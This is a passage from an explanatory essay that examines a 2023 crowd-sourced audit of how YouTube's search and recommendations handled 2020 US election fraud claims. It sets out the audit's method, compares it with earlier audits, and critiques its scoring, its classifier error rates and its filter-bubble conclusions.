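# The crowd-sourced audit of YouTube's election misinformation rules by Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra

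## YouTube's election rules and the audits that came before

*Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), by Prerna Juneja, Md Momen Bhuiyan and Tanushree Mitra, is a study of how YouTube's search engine and recommendations treat false claims about the 2020 US presidential election. Juneja and Mitra worked at the University of Washington, Bhuiyan at Virginia Tech. They recruited 99 YouTube users and, for nine days, ran searches and played videos through those users' accounts to check whether YouTube had acted on such claims as it said it would. Searches returned more videos disputing the fraud claims than promoting them. Playing a video that promoted the claims still led to a few others like it. They concluded that YouTube "largely seems successful in regulating election misinformation" but could still improve.

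### What YouTube promised

Through November 2020, YouTube allowed videos claiming that the election was a fraud. It already banned the claim that widespread fraud or errors had changed the result of a past presidential election, but it treated the current one as open to dispute while officials were still counting. YouTube extended the ban to the 2020 election on December 9, the day after the "safe harbor" deadline for states to settle challenges to their counts. It announced the change in a blog post, *Supporting the 2020 U.S. election* (2020), which also set out separate promises for different videos. YouTube would remove those that break its rules, limit the reach of "borderline" ones, and raise "authoritative" sources.

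The new removal rule covered only videos "uploaded today (or anytime after)" that misled viewers by claiming that widespread fraud or errors had changed the outcome of the 2020 election. YouTube gave the example of a video claiming that a candidate won because of software glitches. A video from November 2020 making the same claim could stay up because it predated the rule. On a plain reading, a new video alleging fraud in one county could also stay up if it didn't say that the fraud decided the election. News coverage and commentary were allowed with enough educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context, but YouTube's post gave no test for how much was enough.

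Borderline content is YouTube's name for videos that come close to breaking its rules without doing so. Authoritative sources are mainly established news organizations. Limiting borderline content and raising authoritative sources are matters of degree, so a single fraud video in somebody's recommendations does not necessarily show that YouTube broke its promise. The promise to limit borderline content was the strongest one that applied to any of those videos from November 2020.

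Alongside the rule, YouTube reported that on average 88% of the videos in the top 10 search results related to elections came from authoritative news sources, as did over 70% of recommendations on election topics. It said it recommended the ten leading authoritative news channels more than 14 times as often as the ten leading non-authoritative ones. It had also terminated over 8,000 channels and removed thousands of election videos since September, but it did so under earlier rules, so those numbers don't measure the effect of the December rule.

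The percentages are hard to use because the post doesn't list the searches or sources behind them. The share of results from authoritative sources also doesn't show how many of the rest were false, since the other 12% of search results included late-night shows and ordinary creators' commentary as well as any misinformation. The figures also combine all users, and someone who had spent November watching fraud videos may have been shown very different videos from everyone else.

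The Tech Transparency Project published an early outside check, *YouTube Still Awash in False Voter Fraud Claims* (2020). A week after the announcement, the group easily found new videos that seemed to break the rule. One, posted on December 10 with "irrefutable evidence of fraud" in its title, drew 44,000 views in six days. Another passed 96,000 views in five days with a YouTube label underneath it naming Joe Biden as president-elect. The group also noticed on YouTube's policy page that channels would get no strikes for this offense until after Inauguration Day on January 20, 2021 (three strikes end a channel). This handful of hand-picked videos is good evidence that YouTube missed some violations in the first weeks, but it doesn't show how many YouTube missed or what an ordinary user would have come across.

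Before the midterm elections, in a September post, YouTube (2022) renewed all of this. It said its systems were putting national and local news outlets up front in search and in the "watch next" panel, and that they were identifying borderline content and "keeping it from being widely recommended". It also said it had removed videos with false claims about 2020, this time without giving any percentages. The removal rule sounds slightly broader in this version. YouTube listed videos claiming that widespread fraud, errors or glitches "occurred" in 2020, and dropped the condition that they changed the outcome. So the promises were still standing two years after the vote, at least on paper. (YouTube withdrew the removal rule in 2023.)

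### How outsiders test an algorithm

An algorithm audit is a systematic outside test of what an automated system, such as a search engine or recommender, shows people. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed the method by analogy with field experiments on discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed tests for racial discrimination in housing. Later researchers sent employers matched résumés that differed only in whether the applicant had a name like Emily or one like Lakisha. Sandvig and colleagues argued that one person trying out a website isn't enough to audit a platform. Platforms personalize what they show, so a bad recommendation to one user could have many causes, and learning much about the system requires a pattern across many trials. They also noted that the housing tests estimated how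 common discrimination was among landlords in general, while an algorithm audit usually targets one company.

Juneja's 2023 doctoral dissertation, *Towards Understanding and Defending Against Algorithmically Curated Misinformation*, which includes the election study as a chapter, compares several ways to audit a platform. Auditors can't read the platform's code because it is proprietary, and scraping web pages misses anything that depends on who is watching. The remaining options are to use fake accounts or real ones.

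In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create fake accounts, use automated browsers to build a viewing history for each, and record the results each account gets. They control nearly everything, including the age on the profile, the location, the videos watched and the wait between searches. If two accounts differ only in viewing history, any difference in their results comes from that history, apart from some noise. The method is also comparatively cheap because there are no participants to recruit. However, the accounts are unrealistic, since an account that has watched twenty flat-earth videos and nothing else doesn't resemble a real person's.

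A crowd-sourced audit uses the accounts of recruited people, with whatever viewing history those accounts have. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) used bots instead in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*. They argue that in crowd-sourced audits, participants' biases get mixed up with the algorithm's behavior, uncontrolled conditions make comparisons difficult, participants are hard to keep active, and their privacy must be protected. Juneja adds the cost of recruitment and the concern that both crowd-sourced and bot audits feed false data into the platform.

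Bots are useful for testing whether a viewing history can change the results at all, but they are a poor way to measure how much misinformation real people encounter, which is what YouTube's promises are about.

### Three earlier audits

Juneja and Mitra had already audited YouTube with bots. In mid-2019, for *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms* (2020), they and Hussein tested five topics: 9/11 conspiracy theories, "chemtrails" (the belief that aircraft trails are harmful chemicals), the flat earth, faked moon landings, and the supposed dangers of vaccines. They made more than 150 Google accounts. Some ran searches with no viewing history, using 49 queries in total. Others first watched 20 popular videos that all took the same side and then searched. The team saved the search results, the up-next video and the top five recommendations, which came to 56,475 videos, 2,943 of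 them distinct. They labeled 462 of the distinct videos as promoting a conspiracy theory, 1,980 as neutral and 501 as debunking one.

For search pages they wanted a number that took account of position, since a falsehood in first place presumably matters more than one in tenth. Give each video a label $x_r$ of 1 if it supports the theory, 0 if neutral and −1 if it opposes it, where $r$ is its rank among $n$ results. The misinformation bias score is then

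$$\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{n} x_r\,(n-r+1)}{n(n+1)/2}$$

With ten results, the top one has a weight of 10 out of 55 and the bottom one has a weight of 1 out of 55. A page of only opposing videos scores −1. A page with one supporting video above nine neutral ones scores about 0.18.

For brand-new accounts, age, gender and location made no significant difference to search results. Viewing history made a difference, mostly in recommendations. Hussein and colleagues described a filter bubble on every topic except vaccines, in which watching videos that support a conspiracy theory leads to more of them. The detailed results, which Juneja reproduces in the dissertation, are less consistent. They fit the pattern reasonably well for 9/11 and chemtrails. For the flat earth, accounts that had watched supporting videos got top five recommendations that leaned less toward the theory than those of accounts that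 had watched opposing videos. On vaccines, recommendations leaned against whatever the account had been watching, which the researchers attributed to YouTube's push against anti-vaccination videos. Vaccine search results leaned toward what the account had watched, but only at p = 0.04, which is weak evidence in a study that tested five topics.

Tomlein and colleagues repeated part of this audit in March 2021, using the same topics and scoring and as many of the original videos as they could. Ten bots per topic each watched 40 supporting videos and then 40 opposing ones, playing each video for up to 30 minutes and running five searches after every second video. Between runs, the team cleared the accounts' histories with Google's delete button, after checking on a small scale that this left nothing behind. The 50 runs collected 17,405 distinct videos, and five annotators labeled 2,914 of them.

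YouTube had changed its policies in the meantime, so the team expected to see less misinformation than in 2019, but mostly they did not. The average search score went from −0.46 to −0.42 and the average recommendation score (a plain mean of the labels, ignoring rank) from −0.07 to −0.04, and neither change was statistically significant. Vaccination results clearly worsened. In the up-next slot, videos opposing misinformation fell from 77% to 19% and those supporting it rose from 1% to 11%. Moon-landing recommendations clearly improved, from −0.08 to −0.32. Recommendations on 9/11 went from 0.14 to 0.26, which Juneja and colleagues later cite as a worsening, though that change was not significant either. A separate comparison within the 2021 runs suggested that watching opposing videos could help undo a bubble. The 9/11 recommendations started at 0.10, rose to 0.42 after the supporting videos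 and fell to 0.07 after the opposing ones.

Tomlein and colleagues were cautious about reading the vaccine numbers as a failed policy, because the videos on YouTube had changed as well as the algorithm. The pandemic had brought in new vaccine material, and some of the chemtrails results were about a Lana Del Rey song with the word in its title. Outside researchers see only the algorithm's output, so they can mistake a change in what people upload for a change in what YouTube promotes. The same problem affects any attempt to judge a policy by its results.

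Both of these audits used bots, and neither dealt with elections. Bisbee, Brown and colleagues studied election fraud videos with real people in *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden* (2022). They recruited Americans through Facebook ads, asked them to install a browser extension, and collected recommendations from 361 of them between October 29 and December 8, 2020, all signed in to their own accounts. Each participant started from a randomly assigned video and clicked through 20 recommendations by a randomly assigned rule, such as always taking the second on the list. This kept participants' choices during the session from affecting the data, so the recommendations reflected what the algorithm had inferred about them. Afterwards, participants rated from 0 to 100 how worried they were about various kinds of election fraud.

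YouTube recommended roughly 410 videos to each participant. Those least concerned about fraudulent ballots got about 4 fraud-related videos, and those most concerned got about 12. The eight extra videos were only about 2% of their recommendations.

Bisbee and colleagues identified "fraud-related" videos with a topic model, a statistical method that groups videos by the words in their titles, descriptions and tags but does not separate those alleging fraud from those refuting it. When they labeled videos by hand, refuting videos outnumbered endorsing ones at every level of worry, although endorsing videos made up a larger share among the most worried participants. They labeled the videos in spring 2021, after YouTube had removed some of them, so they probably undercounted endorsing videos, though only slightly, since missing videos made up 2% of the recommendations. The sample also leaned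 young, educated and Democratic, and the team warned against using it to estimate how much misinformation YouTube carried. They also did not control for subscriptions, so part of the gap may come from skeptics subscribing to channels that covered the fraud story.

Bisbee and colleagues stopped collecting data on December 8, the day before YouTube announced its rule, so their data can't show how the rule changed YouTube's recommendations. They do note that the spread of fraud videos through Twitter posts dropped steeply once YouTube began removing them. This suggests the rule may have had an effect, but it concerns links on Twitter and doesn't show what YouTube itself kept recommending.

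Juneja and colleagues wanted to test the rule on real accounts after it had had time to work. They called this a post hoc audit, meaning one done well after the event, and justified the delay by noting that false claims about the 2020 election were still circulating as the 2022 midterms approached. Bisbee and colleagues had compared skeptics with non-skeptics, but the new audit would compare what YouTube showed the same person after videos that supported, were neutral on or opposed the fraud claims. It would cover search results and homepages as well as the videos that YouTube plays next by default.

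## How the crowd-sourced audit was carried out

Juneja and colleagues chose 88 search queries and 45 videos, used the same ones for every participant, and had a browser extension run the searches and play the videos. The accounts and their histories were real, but the participants didn't choose what the extension searched for or played. The audit therefore shows what YouTube would serve someone who used a real account to look into the fraud claims, but not how often the account's owner ran into those claims in ordinary use.

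### The searches and the seed videos

Some of the queries came from Google Trends, which publishes data on what people search for, including on YouTube. The team looked up two topics, "Election Fraud 2020" and "Presidential Election", for US searches since April 7, 2020, the day Donald Trump made one of his first false claims about mail-in ballots. They took the 15 most popular queries to represent ordinary searches and the 15 least popular to look for "data voids". These are search terms that conspiracy theorists can take over because so few reliable sources use them.

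The other queries came from video tags, the words or phrases that uploaders attach to a video to help people find it. The team took the tags from VoterFraud2020, a public dataset that Anton Abilov and colleagues released in 2021. It lists about 12,000 YouTube videos that people shared on Twitter while promoting or disputing the fraud claims. The videos shared by people promoting the claims had about 200,000 tags. The team picked ten keywords, including "ballot", "harvest" and "dominion" (a maker of voting machines), and took the 15 most common and 15 rarest tags containing each. For the keyword "whistleblower", one of the common tags was "usps whistleblower" and one of the rare ones was "whistleblower jesse morgan".

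They then shortened the list by dropping near-duplicates, queries about other elections, queries in other languages, and names of news channels, anchors or candidates unless an election term came with them. They also dropped queries over five words long as too specific, such as "we've got pictures of the check stubs paid to people to ballot harvest". This probably excluded some data voids, since few reliable videos would match such an odd phrase. The final 88 queries range from "presidential election 2020" to "dominion voting exposed".

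Juneja and colleagues wanted queries that were likely to turn up misinformation, so their audit is a harder test of YouTube than a random sample of election searches would be. A good result is therefore more impressive, but a bad one wouldn't be much evidence about typical searches. Tags also reflect how uploaders hope people will search, and the team acknowledges that participants might have worded their searches differently.

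The seed videos, from which the extension would follow YouTube's recommendations, also came from VoterFraud2020. About 8,900 of its videos were still available when the team checked. The team took the 445 most viewed videos shared by promoters of the false claims and the 445 most viewed shared by critics of the claims, and labeled all 890 by hand. Most had nothing to do with the election. Of the rest, 101 supported the false claims, 74 opposed them and 16 were neutral. The 15 most viewed in each group became the seeds. One supporting seed was a poll worker's account of trying to monitor the vote in Nevada. The neutral seeds included a clip of Rudy Giuliani learning from reporters that Biden had won, and the opposing seeds included John Oliver's *Last Week Tonight* segment on voting by mail.

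The team had only 16 neutral videos to choose from and used nearly all of them, so selecting the most viewed made little difference for that group. Selecting by popularity is a bigger problem for the supporting seeds. Juneja and colleagues concede that YouTube might have specially adjusted the recommendations around well-known misinformation videos, which would make YouTube look better in the audit than it is. They also note that participants might never have watched these videos by choice. They suggest that future audits use newer videos, or a mix of the most and least viewed.

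The seeds also differ in channel as well as stance. Fox News supplied both supporting and neutral seeds, while late-night comedy shows supplied several of the opposing ones. If YouTube tends to follow a video with more from the same channel, a trail from an opposing seed may fill up with comedy clips mocking Trump because of the seed's channel rather than its stance. In their channel analysis, Juneja and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of a seed's channel from other factors. This problem applies equally to comparisons between supporting and opposing seeds.

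### The participants

The team ran three pilot studies, recruiting through Reddit, Facebook ads, Twitter and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. People from Twitter and Mechanical Turk were the most likely to finish, so the team recruited from those two for the main study. Volunteers had to be adults in the United States who had a YouTube account, watched videos mostly in English, used the Chrome browser and were willing to run the extension for nine days. Their computers needed at least 8 gigabytes of memory.

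A second survey asked people about their politics, their YouTube habits and their views on the 2020 election. The team turned away people who failed both attention checks, who didn't use YouTube often, or who hadn't used it for news about the election. 575 people filled in the screening survey, 400 qualified, 99 took part and 94 ran the extension for the full nine days.

The 99 participants included 39 Democrats, 34 independents and 26 Republicans. The team had aimed for equal groups but recruited too few Republicans, even though it accepted only Republicans late in recruitment. About 61% of participants were men, about 61% were white and just over half had a bachelor's degree. Two-thirds lived in states that Biden had won. Twenty-two participants somewhat or strongly agreed that the election had been stolen from Trump.

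The participants weren't a cross-section of YouTube's users. Forty percent said they had used YouTube for election news several times a day, which gave YouTube plenty of viewing to personalize from and made them a reasonable group for testing personalization. The small sample is a bigger limitation when the paper compares Democrats with Republicans. Juneja and colleagues describe the audit as observational, meaning that it doesn't isolate which characteristic of a user produces a difference. Republicans in the sample may also have differed from Democrats in age, location or channel subscriptions.

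The team also relied on participants' own descriptions of how they used YouTube. For ethical reasons, they didn't check these against anyone's account history, so readers can't tell how many participants had been watching election fraud videos before the audit began. If hardly any had, the audit provides little evidence about heavy viewers of such videos, even though every account in it was real.

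### Nine days on one account

Each participant installed TubeCapture, the Chrome extension the team had built for the study, and activated it with a personal code. On the first day, the extension opened two windows in the background: a standard window, where the participant was signed in to YouTube, and an incognito window, where YouTube says it doesn't personalize results. It first saved the YouTube homepage in both.

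Next it opened a seed video that supported the fraud claims, played it for two minutes and saved the page. It then clicked on the up-next video, the one YouTube would play by default, and saved that page. It repeated this until it had five recommended videos, which make up one up-next trail. After doing the same for four more supporting seeds, it saved the homepage again so the team could see whether the trails had changed it. Finally it ran all 88 searches and saved the results.

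On days 2 and 3, TubeCapture repeated the routine with the other ten supporting seeds. At the start of day 4, it deleted the search and watch history it had created, then used neutral seeds for three days. It deleted the history again at the start of day 7, switched to opposing seeds, and deleted the history a last time at the end of day 9. (A diagram in Juneja and colleagues' paper gives three seeds a day, but the text gives five, and 45 seeds in nine days requires five.) Each participant who finished contributed 45 trails, containing 225 recommendations, and 792 pages of search results from the standard window, with a matching set from the incognito window.

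Running both windows on one computer at the same time ruled out differences in location or in the day's news. But YouTube might still give slightly different recommendations to two identical visitors, and the audit had no second incognito window for measuring that variation, so some of the difference between the standard and incognito trails could be noise. In an audit of Amazon in the same dissertation, Juneja did run identical "twin" accounts for this purpose. Where the twins' results seldom matched, she treated the comparison as inconclusive, since noise could have caused any difference.

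The extension also played only two minutes of each of the 15 seed videos, plus the videos in their trails, which is little compared with what a committed viewer watches. The bots of Tomlein and colleagues played their videos for far longer. An audit like this one could detect a quick reaction by YouTube but might miss a slow one.

#### The order of the phases

Every participant went from supporting to neutral to opposing seeds. Any other change over the nine days therefore coincided with the change in seed type, and effects from one phase could carry over into the next. Juneja and colleagues explain that randomly assigning each person to a single seed type would have required many more participants, since there were three political groups and three types. That's a fair reason for showing each person all three types, but it doesn't explain the fixed order. The team could have spread the same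 99 people across the six possible orders.

They relied instead on deleting searches and watched videos. YouTube tells users that deleted searches will stop influencing their recommendations, and that removing watched videos can also change what is recommended. Juneja and colleagues report that Juneja, the first author, tested deletion on a few sample queries and videos and found that it worked almost immediately. They acknowledge that they did not test it on all the queries and videos in the audit.

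According to a footnote in her dissertation, Juneja built up three days of history on a brand-new account and then deleted it, once with videos and searches about presidential elections and once with ones about OLED televisions. She then looked through the homepage and the recommendations beside its top five videos, and judged that the effect of the history had gone. This check is better than relying on YouTube's word, but a new account has no other history, so it's easy to see when its recommendations return to normal. A faint trace of the election videos would be much harder to spot by eye on an account with years of history.

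If deleting the history didn't fully work, that probably didn't create a difference between supporting and opposing seeds. History left over from the first phase would push the later trails toward the fraud claims, making the opposing phase look more like the supporting one. The neutral phase calls for more caution because it came directly after three days of supporting videos, which could account for some of the misinformation in its trails.

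Juneja and colleagues say only that they conducted the audit two years after the election. They don't give the dates of the nine days of collection, which would let readers check what was in the news at the time.

### Protecting the participants

The audit played election misinformation through the accounts of people who hadn't asked to see it, which could have changed what YouTube later recommended to them. A university ethics board approved the pilots and the main study. TubeCapture kept its windows in the background so that participants would not actively watch the videos, and the deletions were partly meant to return the accounts to their earlier state. The extension left email addresses out of the saved pages, encrypted what it sent to the researchers' server, and stopped working once the study was over.

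The team told participants it would delete their YouTube history from the study period. This suggests they also lost the record of anything they watched themselves in those nine days, though the paper describes the deletion as covering only what the extension had created. If the deletion was incomplete and traces of the fraud videos remained in an account, they would have distorted the data and continued to affect that person's recommendations.

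### Labeling 47,000 videos

The audit collected about 47,000 different videos, and the team needed to know which of them supported the fraud claims. In the first round of labeling, Juneja and an undergraduate assistant each labeled 196 videos, using YouTube's policy and earlier research on false stories about the election as guides. After repeated discussions, they still disagreed on 33.6% of the videos. Seven researchers then joined in, labeling 15 videos per round and discussing each one, with advice from a postdoctoral researcher who specialized in election misinformation.

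Under the resulting guidelines, annotators were to start with the title and description, then go through the video or its transcript, and then consider the channel's political bias. They could look up unfamiliar people and events but were to ignore viewers' comments. One video only demonstrated a Dominion voting machine, but its comments made it look like a video about fraud.

A video counts as supporting if it promotes or offers evidence for a misleading story about the election. Footage of dumped mail or destroyed ballots counts if the video uses it to undermine confidence in voting by mail, but not on its own. A live broadcast of a press conference or hearing counts if it highlights fraud claims and gives no context in the title, the description or the opening. Neutral videos, such as a recording of the first presidential debate, are about the election but don't take a side on the false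 claims. Opposing videos dispute or mock the claims. All other videos count as irrelevant, except those in other languages and those that were no longer available.

Juneja and colleagues disclose that all the annotators and the postdoctoral adviser leaned left or center-left, and that this may have affected both the guidelines and how they saw the videos. They don't offer a remedy. I expect conservatives would disagree most with the rule on live broadcasts, since they might well call an unedited hearing neutral. Including a few Republican annotators would have shown how much the annotators' politics mattered. Reporting how often annotators agreed under the final guidelines would have helped show this too, but the paper doesn't include that figure.

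Two researchers labeled 1,196 videos by hand. Three Mechanical Turk workers labeled each of another 545, and the majority decided the label. To qualify, a worker had to study the guidelines and give the same labels as the researchers to three test videos. This test kept out careless workers, but it also selected people who saw those videos as the researchers did, so it wasn't an independent check on political bias. Of the 1,741 videos in total, 124 were labeled supporting, 257 opposing, 228 neutral and 1,132 irrelevant.

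The team used these to train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to label new ones. The final version was a support vector machine, a standard method that finds the boundaries that best separate the categories. It used each video's title, description and tags, giving more weight to distinctive words, along with a rating of the channel's politics. It didn't use transcripts, so it couldn't take into account what anyone said in the video.

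In testing, the classifier was right 91% of the time, up from about 74% for earlier versions. The improvement came after the team added more training videos and used SMOTE, a technique that generates artificial examples resembling the real ones in categories with too few. Juneja and colleagues don't say whether they applied SMOTE before or after setting aside the test videos. If they applied it before, some of the test examples would have closely resembled the training examples, and the 91% figure would be too high.

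#### Why a 9% error rate matters

The classifier labelled 431 videos in the full collection as supporting, 1,868 as opposing, 1,658 as neutral and 43,041 as irrelevant. Supporting videos make up less than 1% of the total. An error rate of 9% would mean about 4,200 wrong labels, nearly ten times the number of supporting videos. If the classifier had mislabelled just 1% of the irrelevant videos as supporting, those 430 errors could account for almost the whole category. It could equally have mislabelled supporting videos as irrelevant.

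We can't tell which of these happened from the overall accuracy, because about 92% of the videos were classified as irrelevant, and a program that called every video irrelevant would score about 92% on a collection like this without finding any misinformation. We need the error rate for each category, to know how many of the 431 really support the fraud claims and how many supporting videos the classifier missed. Juneja and colleagues report neither. They give an F1 score of 0.90, a measure that combines false alarms and misses, but only for all the categories together. They list the 9% error rate as a limitation that could have affected their measurements.

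The effect of these errors depends on their kind. Random errors would mostly make the difference between trails from supporting and opposing seeds harder to see, but a large difference would still show. They wouldn't affect the labels on the seeds, which people assigned. Systematic errors are more worrying, and the channel rating makes them likely. If most supporting videos in the training set came from right-leaning channels, the classifier would tend to label a borderline Fox News video as supporting and a similar CNN video as neutral. Findings about which channels carry the misinformation would then partly reflect the classifier's bias. One wrong label can also count many times, since the same video can appear in many people's results.

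The team could have removed most of the doubt about false alarms by checking the 431 videos by hand. They had already labeled nearly three times that many to train the classifier.

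## What the audit found

Juneja and colleagues applied the misinformation bias score from the 2020 audit, which is negative when a list leans toward opposing videos, to the top ten search results and to trails of five videos. In a trail, the first video has a weight of 5 and the last a weight of 1, and the weights add up to 15. If a trail goes supporting, neutral, neutral, opposing, neutral, the supporting video adds 5 and the opposing one takes away 2:

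$$\frac{5+0+0-2+0}{15}=0.2$$

The score measures which way a list leans, not how much misinformation it contains. Neutral and irrelevant videos count as 0. If a search page has a fraud video in first place, two debunking videos right below it and nothing else on the subject, it scores −0.13. It therefore counts as leaning against the fraud claims, even though viewers see the fraud video first. Videos that YouTube had removed by the time the team labeled them also count as 0. This probably makes the results look slightly better than they were, since YouTube was more likely to remove fraud videos than others.

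### Search results

Signing in made almost no difference to search results. The team compared the lists from the standard and incognito windows using the Jaccard index, the number of videos in both lists divided by the number in either. They subtracted it from 1 to get a personalization score, where 0 means the two lists contain the same videos and 1 means they have none in common. For searches, the scores were near 0 on all nine days, with no significant difference between Democrats, Republicans and independents. A second measure, which takes account of the order of the results, gave the same result.

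The average misinformation score was negative for 84 of the 88 queries, meaning that their results leaned against the false claims. The scores fell into two clusters. Results for queries that combined "fraud" with words like "voter", "election" or "dominion" leaned most strongly against the claims, and "voter fraud claims" had the lowest score. Results for general queries such as "presidential election 2020" also leaned against them, but less strongly.

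Juneja and colleagues conclude that YouTube gives more attention to searches about fraud. That's possible, but a search engine that matched words and favored established news channels might produce the same two clusters without treating fraud searches differently. A search for "presidential election 2020" brings up debates and results coverage, which count as 0. A search for "voter fraud evidence" brings up videos about fraud, and most mainstream news coverage of the fraud claims disputes them.

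The four queries that leaned toward the claims were "stop the steal", "voting machine fraud", "ballots in garbage" and "ballots thrown out". The first was the slogan of the people promoting the claims, and the last two describe supposed incidents in words that a fact-checker's title might not use. They look like mild cases of the data voids the team was looking for. Still, four out of 88 is a good result for YouTube, because the team chose its queries to find misinformation.

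Search results can have a negative score and still contain a lot of misinformation, though. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024), a later audit of YouTube searches about COVID-19 in the United States and South Africa, found that 31.55% of top ten results supported misinformation and 36.03% opposed it. If both kinds were spread evenly down the page, that mix would score about −0.04. The election searches had a much smaller share of misinformation, at least by a count of distinct videos. Of the 4,901 videos in the results, 103 supported the fraud claims and 959 opposed them. The COVID-19 audit also found that misleading videos were still present in US results but further down. Juneja and colleagues scored only the top ten results, so a video supporting the fraud claims in eleventh place wouldn't have affected their search scores.

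The 99 participants saw much the same results, so they were in effect repeating the same 88 searches. The finding is well supported for those queries over those nine days, but more participants wouldn't have made it much stronger.

### Personalization in the trails

The up-next trails were very different in the two windows, with personalization scores between 0.8 and 1. Juneja and colleagues call them highly personalized, but some of the difference must be noise. When Tomlein and colleagues tested identical bots, only about 70% of the recommended videos matched from one run to the next. Differences also build up along a trail, because once two trails part, their next recommendations are based on different videos. If each up-next video had a 70% chance of matching and the trails never rejoined, two identical viewers would get an average personalization score of about 0.7. This is only a rough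 illustration, since the 70% was for whole lists of recommendations and not for the up-next video, but it suggests that noise could account for much of the difference between the windows.

Subscriptions seem to have had some influence on participants' trails. For about half of the participants, no more than 10% of the videos came from channels they subscribed to, but the share was higher for people who subscribed to more news channels (a correlation of 0.71).

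The signed-in trails contained different videos from the incognito trails, but not more misinformation. Their average scores did not differ significantly (t = −0.62, p = 0.53). This is the audit's best evidence that participants' own histories did not lead them toward the fraud claims, but a comparison of averages could miss an effect if personalization led some people toward the claims and others away from them.

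### The seed's share of the score

In every political group, trails from supporting seeds had positive average scores, trails from neutral seeds averaged close to 0, and trails from opposing seeds averaged about −0.5. Juneja and colleagues describe this as a filter bubble effect, in which supporting videos lead to more supporting videos and opposing videos to more opposing ones. They found the effect was stronger for opposing videos.

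However, the scores appear to include the seed itself. The paper describes them as covering five consecutive videos in the trail, which sounds like the five recommendations, but this doesn't fit the paper's table of transitions. The table gives the percentage of steps that went from one kind of video to another, such as from supporting to neutral. Adding up the steps that end in each kind gives the make-up of the recommendations. In Democrats' trails from supporting seeds, only 1.8% of the recommended videos supported the fraud claims, while 8.5% opposed them. These recommendations alone should score slightly below 0, but the published average is 0.28.

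The numbers do fit if the seed counts as the first of the five videos. A supporting seed followed by four neutral videos scores 5/15, or 0.33, and the opposing recommendations bring the average down to about 0.29. The same calculation comes within about 0.01 of each of the nine averages in the paper, assuming that supporting and opposing videos were equally common at every point in a trail.

In the table below, the last column is from Juneja and colleagues and the two before it are derived from their transition percentages.

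| Seeds | Participants | Recommendations supporting the claims | Recommendations opposing the claims | Published average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Democrats | 1.8% | 8.5% | 0.28 |
| Supporting | Republicans | 2.6% | 5.5% | 0.31 |
| Supporting | Independents | 4.2% | 6.2% | 0.33 |
| Neutral | Democrats | 3.3% | 5.8% | −0.02 |
| Neutral | Republicans | 4.6% | 3.6% | 0.01 |
| Neutral | Independents | 5.1% | 5.7% | −0.01 |
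| Opposing | Democrats | 0.9% | 25.1% | −0.49 |
| Opposing | Republicans | 1.0% | 22.8% | −0.49 |
| Opposing | Independents | 1.0% | 25.9% | −0.51 |

So the positive scores come from the seeds, which the researchers chose, not from YouTube's recommendations. If YouTube had followed every seed with only neutral videos, the averages would have been 0.33, 0 and −0.33, and the paper would have reported a filter bubble. The worked example at the start of this section has the same problem. If its supporting video is the seed, YouTube recommended three neutral videos and an opposing one, yet the trail scores 0.2.

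Without the seeds, the filter bubble on the supporting side disappears. In all three groups, supporting videos made up a smaller share of the recommendations after supporting seeds than after neutral ones. Leftover history from the first three days may have raised the figures for neutral seeds, and differences of one or two percentage points are small next to the classifier's 9% error rate. But these figures don't support the claim that watching fraud videos led to more misinformation than watching neutral ones. The bubble on the opposing side remains, with about a quarter of the recommendations after opposing seeds also opposing the claims, compared with less than 9% after other seeds.

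### How often one fraud video led to another

Juneja and colleagues report that steps from one supporting video to another made up less than 2% of the steps in every group's trails. This is a share of all steps, and most steps started from a neutral or irrelevant video. To find out how often a supporting video led to another one, we need to divide by the steps that started from a supporting video. In independents' trails from supporting seeds, 23.53% of steps did so, and 1.78% of all steps went from one supporting video to another:

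$$\frac{1.78}{1.78+19.20+2.55}=\frac{1.78}{23.53}\approx 7.6\%$$

The same calculation gives about 4% for Republicans and 2% for Democrats. A supporting video led to an opposing one more often, 10 to 12% of the time. In trails from opposing seeds, an opposing video led to another opposing video 46 to 51% of the time. All of these percentages are calculated from the transition table and don't appear in the paper.

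The low figures for supporting videos may partly reflect the choice of seeds. Most of the supporting videos in these trails were the seeds themselves, which were among the most viewed fraud videos still on YouTube. In trails from neutral seeds, where YouTube had recommended every supporting video that appeared, 17 to 23% of the steps from a supporting video led to another one. That range comes from only about 50 steps, some of which may involve the same few videos. Still, it fits the team's worry that YouTube might have adjusted the recommendations around well-known misinformation. If so, less popular fraud videos could be more likely to lead to others.

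The team was also troubled by steps from neutral videos to videos supporting the fraud claims. In trails from neutral seeds, these made up 2.7% of steps for Democrats, 3.8% for Republicans and 4.3% for independents. Juneja and colleagues argue that independents may not have made up their minds about the fraud claims, so such videos could persuade them. They also cite earlier research suggesting that Republicans are more susceptible to false election stories. "Neutral" in the transition table includes irrelevant videos, and only 1,082 of the 6,943 distinct videos in the signed-in trails were about the election. Many of these steps may therefore have started from videos that had nothing to do with the election. Counting steps from every type of video, an independent would have met an average of about one supporting video per four trails that began with a neutral seed.

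### Channels

The channel results suggest why opposing videos led to more opposing videos, while supporting videos mostly didn't lead to more supporting ones. Trails tended to stay on the seed video's channel. Trails that included *Last Week Tonight* had an average of 4 videos from it, and those that included Fox News had an average of 3.27. Trails that started from a *Last Week Tonight* or *Saturday Night Live* video included, on average, less than one other channel. Staying on a late-night show's channel brings up more jokes about the fraud claims, but Fox News covers many other subjects, so staying on its channel will often bring up videos that count as neutral. The same tendency could therefore create a bubble of opposing videos and hardly any bubble of supporting ones, regardless of what YouTube was doing about misinformation.

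Recommendations from the same channel don't fully explain the trails, because Fox Business and Sky News Australia supplied no seed videos but appeared in the supporting and neutral trails of more than half of the Republicans. YouTube apparently linked right-leaning channels to each other, though most of the videos it recommended in those trails did not promote the fraud claims.

CNN appeared in the search results for 61.86% of the queries, NBC News for about 40% and Fox News for 27%. Juneja and colleagues also measured how evenly each page of results was divided among channels, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality in which 0 means equal shares. It was below 0.3 for about 96% of queries, which they take as a sign that YouTube ensures a diversity of sources. But the coefficient compares only the channels that appear on a page, so a page of ten CNN videos would also score 0. It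 also doesn't measure political variety, and eight of the ten channels that appeared for the most queries leaned left by the team's ratings.

### Why the significance tests overstate the evidence

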